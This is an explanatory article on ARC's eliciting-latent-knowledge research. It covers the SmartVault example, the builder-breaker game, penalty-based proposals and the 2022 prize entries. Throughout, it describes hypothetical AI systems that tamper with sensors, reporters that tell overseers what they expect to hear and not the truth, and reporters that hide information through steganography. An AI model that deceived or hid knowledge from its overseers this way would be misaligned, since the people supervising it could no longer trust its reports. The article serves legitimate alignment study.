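# Worst-case testing of alignment proposals and what repeated failure says about practical tractability

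## Eliciting latent knowledge and the builder-breaker game

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment. A trained model can learn facts about the world that never appear in its output, and humans may be unable to check some of them. Solving ELK means finding a training method that gets the model to report these facts anyway. ELK is also the best-known problem studied with a strict research method, in which a proposal counts as failed once anyone can describe one plausible situation where it breaks.

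The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out that style in his essay *My research methodology* (2021), where he described his work as alternating between thinking of an alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it leads to an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. That December, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this process into a game between a builder and a breaker and played it on a single problem. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mostly on alignment theory.

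### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a great many sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them.

This AI uses a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. Humans judge forecast videos, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences to find one whose forecast footage the second model judges to be good. People only have to judge how things look at the end, so they don't need to understand the chosen plan, which may be far too complicated to follow.

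Some of the plans the search covers may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The forecast footage would then show a diamond on its pedestal, and the raters would approve a plan that loses the real one. More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible. But they are unwilling to rely on cameras, because extra sensors may stop being effective against a sufficiently sophisticated planner, and because an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is already in a bad position.

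"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes using information already inside the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because someone is about to tamper with the camera, then its internal computation must contain information about the tampering, which is the latent knowledge. A rater who could ask whether the diamond is still in the room, and get a truthful "no", would reject the plan without needing to know how the theft works.

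### Two reporters with the same score

The reporter is an added component that shares the predictor's internal computation and uses it to answer such questions in ordinary language. The difficulty is training it. An obvious strategy is to let a weak AI run the vault at first, so that humans can follow everything, and to train the reporter on questions whose answers those humans are sure of. The developers then hope that the reporter keeps answering honestly once a stronger AI takes over and the humans can no longer follow.

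To explore how this might go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by arrows in which the probability of each variable's value depends on the variables that point to it. They assume that humans also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. A human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a separate variable for every position in space, recording what is there.

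The developers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. It goes through the positions, finds the diamond, and sets the human variable to match. They do not want a human simulator, which reads only the footage and the action sequence and works out what a human would believe after seeing them. If a thief has left a perfect fake on the pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

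On the training questions, however, the two reporters are indistinguishable. For each question, let *t* be the true answer and *h* the answer a human gives after seeing the footage and the actions. Humans supply the labels, so the label is *h*. The direct translator answers *t* (assuming the predictor is correct), and the human simulator answers *h*. The developers use only questions that humans can check, so *h* = *t* and both reporters get every question right. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, the numerical measure of its errors, and the loss is the same for both. If a labeller makes a mistake, *h* differs from *t* but the label is still *h*, so the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator.

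Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since made a version of this argument into a theorem. Their example is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, from labels that a human engineer provides. Even if every label is right, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" fit the training data equally well, and they come apart on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer. The proof has two parts:

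- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and a model can learn the pattern in them, then every fully capable model will imitate the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, then training may still produce the imitator, so long as the training strategy is indifferent between models that perform equally well.

This result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. The second part rules out certainty for developers, but it doesn't estimate how often training would produce the imitator. It also covers only strategies that judge a model by its behaviour. It therefore excludes several later proposals in the 2021 report, which favour some reporters over others because of how they compute their answers. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the humans and the model share one set of variables, so they leave out the problem of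 a mismatch between the two Bayes nets in the SmartVault example.

### The rules of a round

In the game, the builder proposes training strategies and the breaker looks for cases in which they fail. Christiano and colleagues divide a round into five steps, and the easy-questions strategy for the SmartVault shows what each of them involves:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy: train the reporter on questions that humans can answer with confidence.
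2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail: the predictor and the humans reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that test case: the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead: the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible. This can mean pressing the breaker for details until an inconsistency turns up, or arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

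If the builder wins the argument in step 5, the game returns to step 2 and the breaker needs a new test case. If the breaker wins, the strategy has failed and the builder must propose another. In practice, the builder often gets to revise the description from step 3 before abandoning the strategy, sometimes by borrowing an idea from the breaker's bad reporter.

In this game, a counterexample is a described situation, not necessarily a likely one, in which the proposal yields a clearly bad result. Christiano and colleagues say that no real model will reason by running one tidy Bayes net. They keep this test case because it is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, and a strategy meant to work whatever the model's internal structure must work there too. They also doubt that the messiness of real models would make honest reporting easier, though they do not try to prove it.

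The game is mostly informal. The builder usually starts with a rough idea that could become many different strategies, and the breaker looks for a way to defeat all of them. When the breaker gets stuck, the builder has to fill in details, which gives the breaker more to attack. Both players may be vague as long as they could be precise if challenged, much as mathematicians skip steps of a proof that they are confident they could fill in. A round can therefore take far less time than an experiment.

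Christiano and colleagues hoped for one of two outcomes. They might find a strategy that appears to work on paper, which researchers could then start testing on real models. Or they might find a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible. Christiano had already counted something like the second outcome as a victory in *My research methodology*, because a simple case that nobody can handle would help locate the fundamental difficulty.

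Neither outcome would be a proof. A strategy "works on paper" when people have tried hard to break it, perhaps for years, and failed, and a test case "defeats everything" when the players have run out of ideas. In the essay, Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks as if it works. In the report, he gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible, and a 25% chance that the following year would bring progress major enough to change the outlook.

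### Why the solution has to be competitive

A solution in the game must be competitive, meaning that training a system with the safety measure takes little more computation than training the same system without it, and the result performs almost as well. Christiano and colleagues call the system without the safety measure the unaligned benchmark. If solutions didn't have to be competitive, the builder could win by refusing to build AI systems whose plans nobody understands, or by having people study the predictor for a few thousand years before switching it on.

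The report's problem statement starts with a model *M* and a training procedure that minimises some loss *L*. The builder must supply a modified model *M*⁺ that has the same inputs and outputs as *M* but can also answer a question *Q* in natural language. Training *M*⁺ must take a similar amount of computation, the trained *M*⁺ must run in similar time, and its loss must be close to *M*'s when nobody asks it a question. Given *Q*, it must not produce an answer *A* while unambiguously "knowing" that some other answer *A*′ is better. A footnote adds that, ideally, the extra computation *M*⁺ needs should grow more slowly than the computation *M* needs.

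This is because someone will have a strong incentive to build AI systems that choose incomprehensible plans if those systems are very effective, and a safe alternative at ten times the price may do little to stop that. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the competitive disadvantage of alignment into lost performance, added effort and money, and delayed release, and argues that companies in a highly competitive market cannot accept much of it. How much they can accept is partly an empirical question. Christiano's essay says it matters a great deal whether an aligned system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as the benchmark.

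The breaker can therefore win either by showing that a strategy would lead to dishonest answers or by showing that, in some plausible world, it would work only with a prohibitive amount of computation. One of the report's later counterexamples uses the second approach.

### Three standards and the question they raise

The game applies a worst-case standard, under which a proposal must work in every plausible situation, whatever the trained model's internals turn out to be. A cook applies a similar standard when making dinner for a guest with a deadly nut allergy. One plausible way for nuts to get into the sauce is reason enough to drop the recipe, even if the meal would probably have been fine.

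A proposal meets an average-case standard if it works with high probability over the situations expected to arise. A commuter applies this standard when she leaves home forty minutes before her train because the trip takes less than that on nearly every morning, even though she knows a burst water main would make her miss it. Unlike the cook, she needs a decent idea of how often each kind of morning occurs to apply her standard.

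A proposal is empirically adequate when tests on real models show that it works well enough for a stated use. Similarly, a hiker whose jacket has kept them dry on several rainy weekends can call it adequate for day walks in the rain, but has learned little about how it would perform on a glacier in winter.

The borders between standards are not sharp, because much depends on the word "plausible". A reader who commented on Christiano's essay placed his method between two other standards. The weaker one requires only that failure not look like the most likely outcome, which is less demanding than even the average-case standard. The stronger one requires that nobody be able to think of any failure that is logically and physically possible. Christiano replied that he did not see much difference between his own standard and the stronger one, and saw no need to draw the line firmly.

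The record is poor by the worst-case standard. Christiano and colleagues say that none of the strategies in their report works in the worst case, and no published proposal has survived the game since. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, the organisation no longer pursues most of the report's approaches. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by one of its researchers, sets a probabilistic goal of estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then training the model until the estimate is acceptably small, at a manageable extra cost.

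Even if every proposal loses this game, one of them might still be good enough to use. A counterexample shows that a strategy fails in some case, but the game doesn't measure how likely that case is. The Alignment Research Center concedes on its website that its method may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. But Christiano and colleagues chose the strict standard because they feared that methods that work on today's models might stop working, with little warning, soon after AI systems outstrip humans. Whether a losing strategy works in practice depends largely on whether the features that defeat it in an invented test case also appear in the models people train.

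## Running the game on proposals for eliciting latent knowledge

The easy-questions strategy lost because the direct translator and the human simulator score equally well on every question that humans can check. To break the tie, a builder can look for training questions that the human simulator gets wrong or, failing that, keep the same data and add a penalty that is larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues tried three ways of improving the data and then five penalties. The breaker had an answer to all eight, though some answers were much weaker than others.

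### Better training data

Suppose a trusted human operates the vault's actuators by hand and tries to fool the humans watching. The operator knows the trick, so their labels can be right where an observer's would be wrong. Say the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gets a training question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

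The breaker replies with a better human simulator. The operator found vulnerability 9 by ordinary human thinking, and an observer who checked all hundred would have found it too, so the bad reporter can simulate an observer who checks them all. Perfect inference in the human Bayes net would take far too much computation, but the reporter only has to do as well as it can. If the predictor correctly forecast clean footage, it must have identified the vulnerability that made the footage clean, and a reporter that does its best in the human net should identify it as well. If the predictor missed the vulnerability, both reporters answer wrongly. The two reporters therefore give the same answer to every training question. Later, the AI running the vault corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting transistor physics that no human understands, and only the direct translator reports the tampering.

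Since the gap now lies in what humans don't know, the builder's next strategy is to teach them. Christiano and colleagues call everything people do to improve their understanding of the world "doing science", from reading books to running experiments, and they propose that AI assistants speed it up. Developers might train the assistants by debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, or by iterated amplification, which splits a task into pieces until humans can check the smallest ones. These methods have many problems, but for this round Christiano and colleagues assume that they work and that the assistants describe their findings honestly. An operator who has learned the transistor physics can then build tricks on it, and even perfect inference in the old human net would mislabel those tricks.

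This strategy fails if science is a less efficient way to learn some things than gradient descent, which trains the predictor by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The explainer might take far more resources to train. Because a solution has to be competitive, the assistants get limited resources, which may not be enough to teach humans everything the predictor has learned. The bad reporter then simulates the best-informed humans that those resources can produce. A builder could still win this round by showing that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues accept that as a legitimate move but did not see how anyone would show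 it.

If gradient descent is more efficient than science, perhaps humans could use it to revise their own beliefs. Imitative generalization, a speculative method, trains a model of how people would predict events after each change they could make to their Bayes net. It then searches for the change that gives the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. The search can use as much computation as training the unaligned benchmark would, so it ought to close the gap between science and gradient descent. A human who has adopted the resulting net could operate the vault, understand what happened and label the results.

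### Ontology mismatch

The breaker's answer to imitative generalization is that the best predictive net may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". Or it may keep those variables but change what they mean, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopted such a net could forecast the footage extremely well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. This kind of difference between a model's concepts and human concepts, with no obvious translation from one to the other, is called an ontology mismatch.

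In a tidy example from physics, humans think in terms of solid bodies and fluids while an AI's model contains only atoms and empty space. Christiano and colleagues find this a useful mental picture but don't expect it to happen, and they suspect the mismatch would be relatively easy to translate if it did. An AI might also use higher-level concepts than people do, and forecast events from principles about memes and sociology without referring to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's internals don't divide into abstractions a person would recognise. As evidence, they noted in 2021 that researchers who looked inside large language models could recognise some of the structures and computations but not a great many others. They thought the models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had located yet, but also that part of the computation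 might be alien and have no short explanation.

The builder may still be able to overcome a mismatch. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the code. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules alone, but with the program, people might match its parts to familiar things within a few years, because the right match would be obvious once someone found it. Christiano and colleagues hope that an unfamiliar Bayes net would work the same way. But they could not describe how people would recognise the right match for every net the breaker might propose, and a naive search for a match might find the human simulator again.

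They call the task of finding this match ontology identification, and they were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. Much of the rest may lie in predictors that themselves learn or plan while they compute. If a predictor builds a small model of some part of the world for each new input, that inner model may also hold latent knowledge that has to be elicited. Christiano and colleagues set this case aside because they expected any solution to it to build on a solution to the simpler problem.

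### Penalties on complexity and computation

Better data had not separated the two reporters, so the builder turned to how they compute their answers. Training would now minimise

question-answering loss + λ × penalty,

where λ is a number that sets how heavily the penalty counts. Both reporters have the same question-answering loss, so training should find the one with the smaller penalty.

The human simulator has to contain the whole human Bayes net because it reruns human reasoning starting from the footage. The direct translator only needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, not how the concepts relate to one another. Penalizing the reporter's complexity therefore looks like a promising way to favor the direct translator.

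The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator's complexity depends only on the human net, while the direct translator's can grow with the predictor's net. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the human simulator has a fixed complexity of 10⁹ units and the direct translator needs 10 units for each node, or variable, in the predictor's net. The two are equally complex when the predictor has 10⁸ nodes. With a million nodes, the translator's complexity is 10⁷ units, making it a hundred times simpler than the simulator. With ten billion nodes, its complexity is 10¹¹ units, a hundred times the simulator's. Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies both complexities by the same factor.

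Christiano and colleagues also consider training a separate reporter for each narrow type of question, such as where diamonds are. That reporter would need only a few definitions, while a human simulator would still need the entire human model to answer well. If this cut the translator's invented penalty to 0.1 units per node, the break-even point would move to 10¹⁰ nodes. Training would then favor the translator for larger predictors than before, but it would still favor the human simulator above that size.

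Christiano and colleagues use Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules, to make precise the claim that translation keeps getting harder as predictors grow. Their predictor tracks individual cells. The humans in the example see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and think in terms of objects that stay still, flicker or glide. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human simulator stores only how the objects behave, so its complexity grows more slowly. A similar comparison holds for computation time. The growth rates are partly assumptions, and Christiano and colleagues concede that a predictor of the physical world could not grow more complex indefinitely, because the world has finite complexity. But they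 thought it was already plausible that translating the deep learning models of 2021 would be quite complex.

A penalty on computation time starts from a similar intuition. The human simulator has to reason through the human net to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look the answer up. Looking things up could also become slow in a predictor with 10¹³ nodes, which resembles the previous counterexample. But the direct translator can reuse the hard inference the predictor has already done in its own net, while the human simulator must do its inference from scratch. This saving might grow as the predictor gets larger.

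To win, the breaker has to assume that the training questions never require much inference in the human net. The builder therefore needs questions that are hard to answer by simulating a human but easy to answer by looking at what happened. Problems that no feasible computation can solve, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, don't necessarily help, because the predictor may be unable to solve them either. Christiano and colleagues say that this counterexample leaves "much more hope" than the ones before it, since they could not rule out that a clever dataset would work. They would also accept a reporter that was not completely honest. If the reporter with the lowest loss merely contained a direct translator as one of its parts, they thought the hardest part of the problem would be over, because there would finally be a training objective that direct translation helps to achieve.

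### Penalties on where and how the reporter looks

The predictor computes the forecast video last, and a reporter that relies on it is suspicious. The builder can let the reporter select which of the predictor's internal values to read, then penalize it for all the computation that went into them. The builder also penalizes the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing its work.

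In one scenario, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond. Long after the robber has gone, the screen rips and the human watching sees that something is wrong. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator also needs the predictor to have computed the rip, because the human's belief depends on it.

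In some cases, however, the predictor can compute what the human will believe before it computes what is true. For example, a very competent robber might first rig the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and then go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. When the robber rigs the camera, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the robber will take the diamond, but it can already predict that the human will never believe the diamond was stolen. A reporter can therefore save computation by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond is in the room or the human will think so. If this shortcut ever speeds up an answer during training, the penalty will favour the reporter that uses it, and that reporter would then report that the rigged vault is safe.

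The builder can also exploit the fact that a translator is specific to one predictor, as a dictionary is to one language. To find out whether a diamond is in the room, the translator might check whether nodes 38 and 187 of the predictor's net have equal values. Rearranging the net would make the translator's answers meaningless. The human simulator only needs to find the video, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. This suggests penalizing a reporter according to how many different predictors it works with.

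Christiano and colleagues justify the idea by arguing that someone who knows the human net, and exactly how it corresponds to the predictor's net, already knows a good deal about the predictor. The translator's parameters can therefore also help specify the predictor, and a description of both together may be hardly longer than one of the predictor alone. That would fix the weakness of the plain complexity penalty.

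A bad reporter can avoid the new penalty by memorising the predictor. Before each answer, it makes a random spot check of the predictor. If the check matches what it memorised, it simulates a human, and otherwise it answers nonsense. It then works with exactly one predictor, and the check adds almost no computation time. Memorising takes few parameters if the predictor is simple to describe. A low-level model of physics could have an enormous number of nodes and still have a short description, because every atom obeys the same laws. Christiano and colleagues raise a difficulty with this argument, since a good predictor also has to specify the starting arrangement of all those atoms, including the ones that make up people. They doubt that this saves the builder's proposal but say the question isn't completely settled.

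### Checking for consistent answers

Each penalty so far has scored the reporter on one input at a time. The last one compares the reporter's answers across many inputs, because answers that look fine individually may form an odd pattern together.

Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example. Let X be an innocuous-looking feature of the vault's actions, such as repeated access to one location in memory, that helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor models this effect and puts the chance of tampering, given X, at 49%. Humans can notice X but don't understand its importance, so they put the chance at 1%. Both give the vault a 1% chance of stopping the robber. When X occurs, the predictor therefore gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe, whereas humans give it only 2%.

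The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of these cases and a successful defence in 1%. It treats the two as independent, so they coincide in about 0.5%. The human simulator predicts what a human would infer from the footage, in which the diamond looks safe half the time. To a human, tampering and a successful defence explain this equally well, so the simulator reports each in about 25% of cases. A human who has found one explanation doesn't need the other, so the simulator almost never reports both. On these assumptions they coincide about 0.25% of the time (Christiano and colleagues write 0.5%, which doesn't affect the argument), whereas independent events with these frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. A penalty on this unexplained negative correlation would apply to the human simulator but not to the direct translator.

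A bad reporter could respond by simulating a human, looking for pairs of events that the simulation would correlate wrongly, and shifting its answers in the opposite direction. To do this, it must determine whether humans overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe when X occurs. Running the full predictor many times to find out would take a lot of compute, so the breaker assumes that a medium-sized model can find the same human errors. If the human net has size *N* and the predictor's net has size 10¹²*N*, a model of size 2*N* might reveal many of those errors with a trivial amount of compute compared with direct translation.

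This is the most speculative of the breaker's replies. It assumes that there is a dishonest way to pass the checks and that a reporter can use it with little computation, and Christiano and colleagues offer only general reasons for believing either. They suspect that a dishonest way always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth. It is less clear that it would take little computation. When the checks use randomly chosen inputs, a bad reporter has to give answers that fit with its answers to questions it hasn't seen, like accomplices whom the police question in separate rooms. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give direct translation a large computational advantage.

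| Proposal | What breaks it | How firmly ARC held the counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Train on questions that humans can answer | The human simulator scores equally well | Could not say which reporter training would find, but counted the possibility as enough |
| A human operator labels their own tricks | Better inference in the human net | Firmly, apart from subtleties about how hard that inference is |
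| AI assistants improve human understanding | Gradient descent may learn more cheaply than science | Plausible on its face; a builder might still refute it |
| Humans adopt the best predictive model | Ontology mismatch | Firmly as a worst case, but unsure how much of ELK's difficulty it contains |
| Penalise complexity | The predictor may be very large | Firmly; expected it to defeat essentially every penalty of this type |
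| Penalise computation time | The training questions may need little inference in the human net | Left "much more hope"; a clever dataset might still work |
| Penalise dependence on late variables | What a human will believe can be settled before the truth is | Without reservation, though optimistic about improving the penalty |
| Penalise working with many predictors | A bad reporter can memorise a predictor that is simple to describe | Fairly firmly; the question was not completely settled |
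| Penalise inconsistency across inputs | A bad reporter may pass the checks cheaply | "Very far from watertight" |

Christiano and colleagues at first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss that favours the direct translator. By the end, several of their penalties could do this in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure that ELK contained a fundamental difficulty rather than a series of technical ones. They also had three unfinished ideas without clear counterexamples, partly because the ideas were too imprecise to refute.

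One of these combines the penalties with imitative generalization. If the reporter with the lowest loss is a direct translator plus some misleading shortcuts, humans could search for both parts, use them together during training, and discard the shortcuts afterwards. Christiano and colleagues give less than a 50% chance that the penalties can be improved enough for this to work.

Another idea is to specify a concept by a few facts about it. A reporter could store that diamonds are rare, hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle, then search the predictor's net for something consistent with those facts. This might make the direct translator short enough to beat the human simulator. The builder would still have to describe a search that can't return the human simulator, and it isn't clear that such a description exists.

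Christiano and colleagues were most excited by the idea of examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's internal structure is, while the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for consistent stories. They could not yet define a "reason" mathematically, and ARC later took up that question in its work on formal explanations of model behaviour.

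### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that handled the counterexamples ARC had already described, so that the breaker would need to assume something new about the world to defeat it. A strategy could win even if ARC already knew of such an assumption. ARC was also willing to pay extra to entrants who supplied a novel counterexample to their own idea.

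An entry had to handle all the existing counterexamples at once or show that they could not all hold together. In the test world set out by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), direct translation can be arbitrarily complex and slow, while simulating a human is comparatively simple and fast. The predictor's net is enormous but has a short description, and it can sometimes compute what people will believe before it can compute what is true. ARC also warned entrants that the breaker usually looks for a model that gives whatever answers minimise the builder's stated loss. It suspected that better data alone could not solve ELK, so it set a higher standard for proposals that assess only a reporter's behaviour.

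The contest was partly meant to teach people the problem well enough to start contributing. Holden Karnofsky, a board member of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), encouraged others to enter in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, arguing that it asked for a single move and counter-move rather than a solution to an overwhelming research problem. The first round attracted 30 proposals from 25 people and paid out $70,000, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but his board seat made him ineligible.

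The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. No entry received the advertised maximum of $50,000. The number of prizes is only a rough measure of how many proposals forced a new move, since ARC admits that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. The proposals were also far from independent. Most explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and ARC says it had underestimated how much the entries would converge.

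#### Human simulators in disguise

Many entries tried to identify the human simulator by some feature, and the breaker responded by describing a human simulator without it. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator never distinguishes between worlds with identical footage. But a bad reporter can earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the worlds that fit the footage. ARC gave the best of these proposals only honourable mentions. Other entrants proposed penalising reporters that would help another model predict human behaviour. The breaker's counterexample is a human simulator so scrambled that extracting its model of humans is harder than learning one from scratch. ARC had already assumed that human simulation could be much simpler and faster than direct translation, so even a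 scrambled simulator could still be simpler and faster.

The largest group of winners wanted the reporter to be useful to another AI. Varma and Kumar, with Victoria Krakovna, proposed a bottleneck that makes the predictor rely on the reporter's output for its forecasts. A human simulator passes on less of the model's knowledge than a direct translator, so the forecasts should be less accurate wherever they require superhuman understanding.

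Entries in this group face the problem of steganography, or hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. The reporter could encode information for the other AI in its choice of words, or in made-up answers to questions that humans can't check. Proposals that this trick defeated received only an honourable mention. Better proposals restricted the reporter to short answers and required the answers to be consistent with each other. To defeat these, the breaker had to assume that the reporter could efficiently encode information in its choice among whole worlds that look plausible to humans, for instance in what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded these proposals prizes.

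Abram Demski's entry used the reporter to explore hypothetical cases in the predictor. Developers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the later computation, and check whether the other answers still make sense to a human. ARC's counterexample is a bad reporter that monitors one fixed part of the predictor's state. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If someone has altered it, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of the hypothetical case and simulates a human thinking about that case. Encoding this description can take a smaller change than any realistic intervention, so the developers' search for the smallest change selects it.

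In a related proposal, the predictor hands part of its work to a second model that reasons in human terms. The hope was that the predictor would get the most useful work out of this model by describing the situation honestly. But the predictor could instead describe a fictitious room containing a computer that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs. The second model would then work on that calculation, and its beliefs would have almost nothing to do with the real vault.

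#### Predictors without a convenient structure

Other winners assumed the predictor had some orderly structure, and the breaker proposed a predictor without it. Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, suggested that a reporter's answers should not jump when the world changes only slightly. In a series of thefts, for example, the robber might raise a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator would give much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator would report the theft nine times and then abruptly say the diamond is safe.

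To use this difference, developers need a way to measure how similar two worlds are. The obvious measure is how close the predictor's internal states are. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor describes the world in sentences, so inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes the meaning. With such a predictor, the direct translator is the reporter whose answers change sharply between similar states.

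Other entrants wanted each answer to depend on only a small, fixed set of the predictor's internal values. That would work for a simulation in which every location has its own place in memory. But if the predictor keeps a running list of facts, a fact's place in memory may depend on the order in which the others were added, so a fixed set of values will often not include it.

Three winning entries proposed growing the reporter along with the predictor. Developers would start with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer questions, then train slightly stronger predictors, adjusting the reporter a little each time. ARC notes that many machine-learning researchers similarly expect a system that is honest early on to stay honest, because this takes only small updates. Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of modelling the world, such as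 a Game of Life model that first tracks only cells and later tracks gliders as well. The new mode may have almost no influence on the forecasts at first, but translating it requires a whole new translator. If simulating a human is simpler, training may add a human simulator for the new mode, and the reporter will then be honest only when the relevant knowledge is in the old one.

#### Variations on the earlier counterexamples

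Several prize-winning ideas ran into the problem that what a human will believe can be easier to determine than the truth. If a reporter is penalized for each internal value it chooses to read, then in some cases it needs fewer values to predict the human's belief than to find the truth. Giving the reporter random subsets of the values doesn't reliably help, because any subset large enough for direct translation may also be large enough for human simulation. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an entrant known as P, proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it can still answer questions but no longer reveals the footage. ARC replied that the most efficient compression might simulate a human and discard whatever means nothing to people. ARC was unsure that anyone could compute such a compression, and it granted that the proposal makes a bad reporter's job harder.

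Entries about better human judgement met the same response as those about AI assistants. One idea was to train on a series of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that the reporter extrapolates to the truth, but the reporter could instead simulate an evaluator somewhat more careful than any in the training data, who still misses some tampering. Training in realistic simulations, where developers know the true answers, would avoid human labels. ARC doubted that anyone could build simulations varied and realistic enough for the resulting predictor to compete with one trained on the real world. Another suggestion was to train many reporters and select those that agree, but if most of them are human simulators, this favours the simulators. Christiano and colleagues' own practical suggestion was to distrust an action if any reporter in a varied group reports tampering.

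Finally, some entrants wanted better sensors. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* traces several early proposals to the hopes that further sensors or experiments could expose an AI that has tampered with one sensor, and that covert tampering resembles tampering people can see. Under the contest rules, proposals could not rely on either hope. After the tampering, the camera and actuators might be connected only to a convincing simulation, so that no later action reveals a problem, and the steps towards undetectable tampering might have nothing recognisable in common with steps towards the detectable kind. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a prize recipient disputed ARC's case against a strategy in which the AI predicts the readings of hypothetical sensors.

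Even a direct translator might not protect the diamond if the sensor tampering is thorough enough. *Is ELK enough?* imagines a plan that feeds every sensor the data it would have received if the AI had done nothing. The plan contains all the information needed to work out where the diamond ends up, but a predictor can forecast the footage correctly by modelling an undisturbed vault, without computing the diamond's real location. The direct translator would then say the diamond was in the vault, wherever it really was. It would be reporting everything the predictor had computed about the diamond, so the owner could lose the diamond even though the training strategy had not failed at ELK.

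## Judging whether a counterexample should count

The owner can therefore lose the diamond without the breaker winning the round. To win, according to Christiano and colleagues, the breaker has to argue three things about the trained model:

- It understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how humans would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms.
- Its answer is unambiguously wrong. Usually this means that the question concerns something concrete in the world, and that the situation is a central example of a concept such as tampering.
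- It knows that its answer is wrong. This is most likely when the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

### A quick swap and a slow one

Suppose a thief steals the diamond and leaves a convincing fake. If the model can predict what people say about diamonds and about things being "still in the room", it should understand the question "Is the diamond still in the room?" "Yes" is plainly wrong, even if the owner could never understand how the theft worked. The model also forecasts a diamond on camera because it predicts that the fake will be there. So if the reporter answers "yes", the breaker wins.

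Suppose someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms with new carbon atoms, one at a time, over many years. The model may understand the question and keep track of every atom, but "yes" is no longer unambiguously wrong. Christiano and colleagues call this a non-central example of robbery, and the breaker can't win with it.

A breaker could probably still use the slow swap as a counterexample by asking why the diamond looks unchanged. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which somebody replaces a chair one tiny piece at a time within a minute. People can argue about whether it is still the same chair, but a reporter is unambiguously wrong if it answers that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

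Rewording doesn't always help. If an AI knows that viruses cause flu but its overseers blame miasma, most questions about miasma have no clear right answer because the overseers' concept is too loose. Christiano and colleagues say they would never accept such a case as a compelling counterexample.

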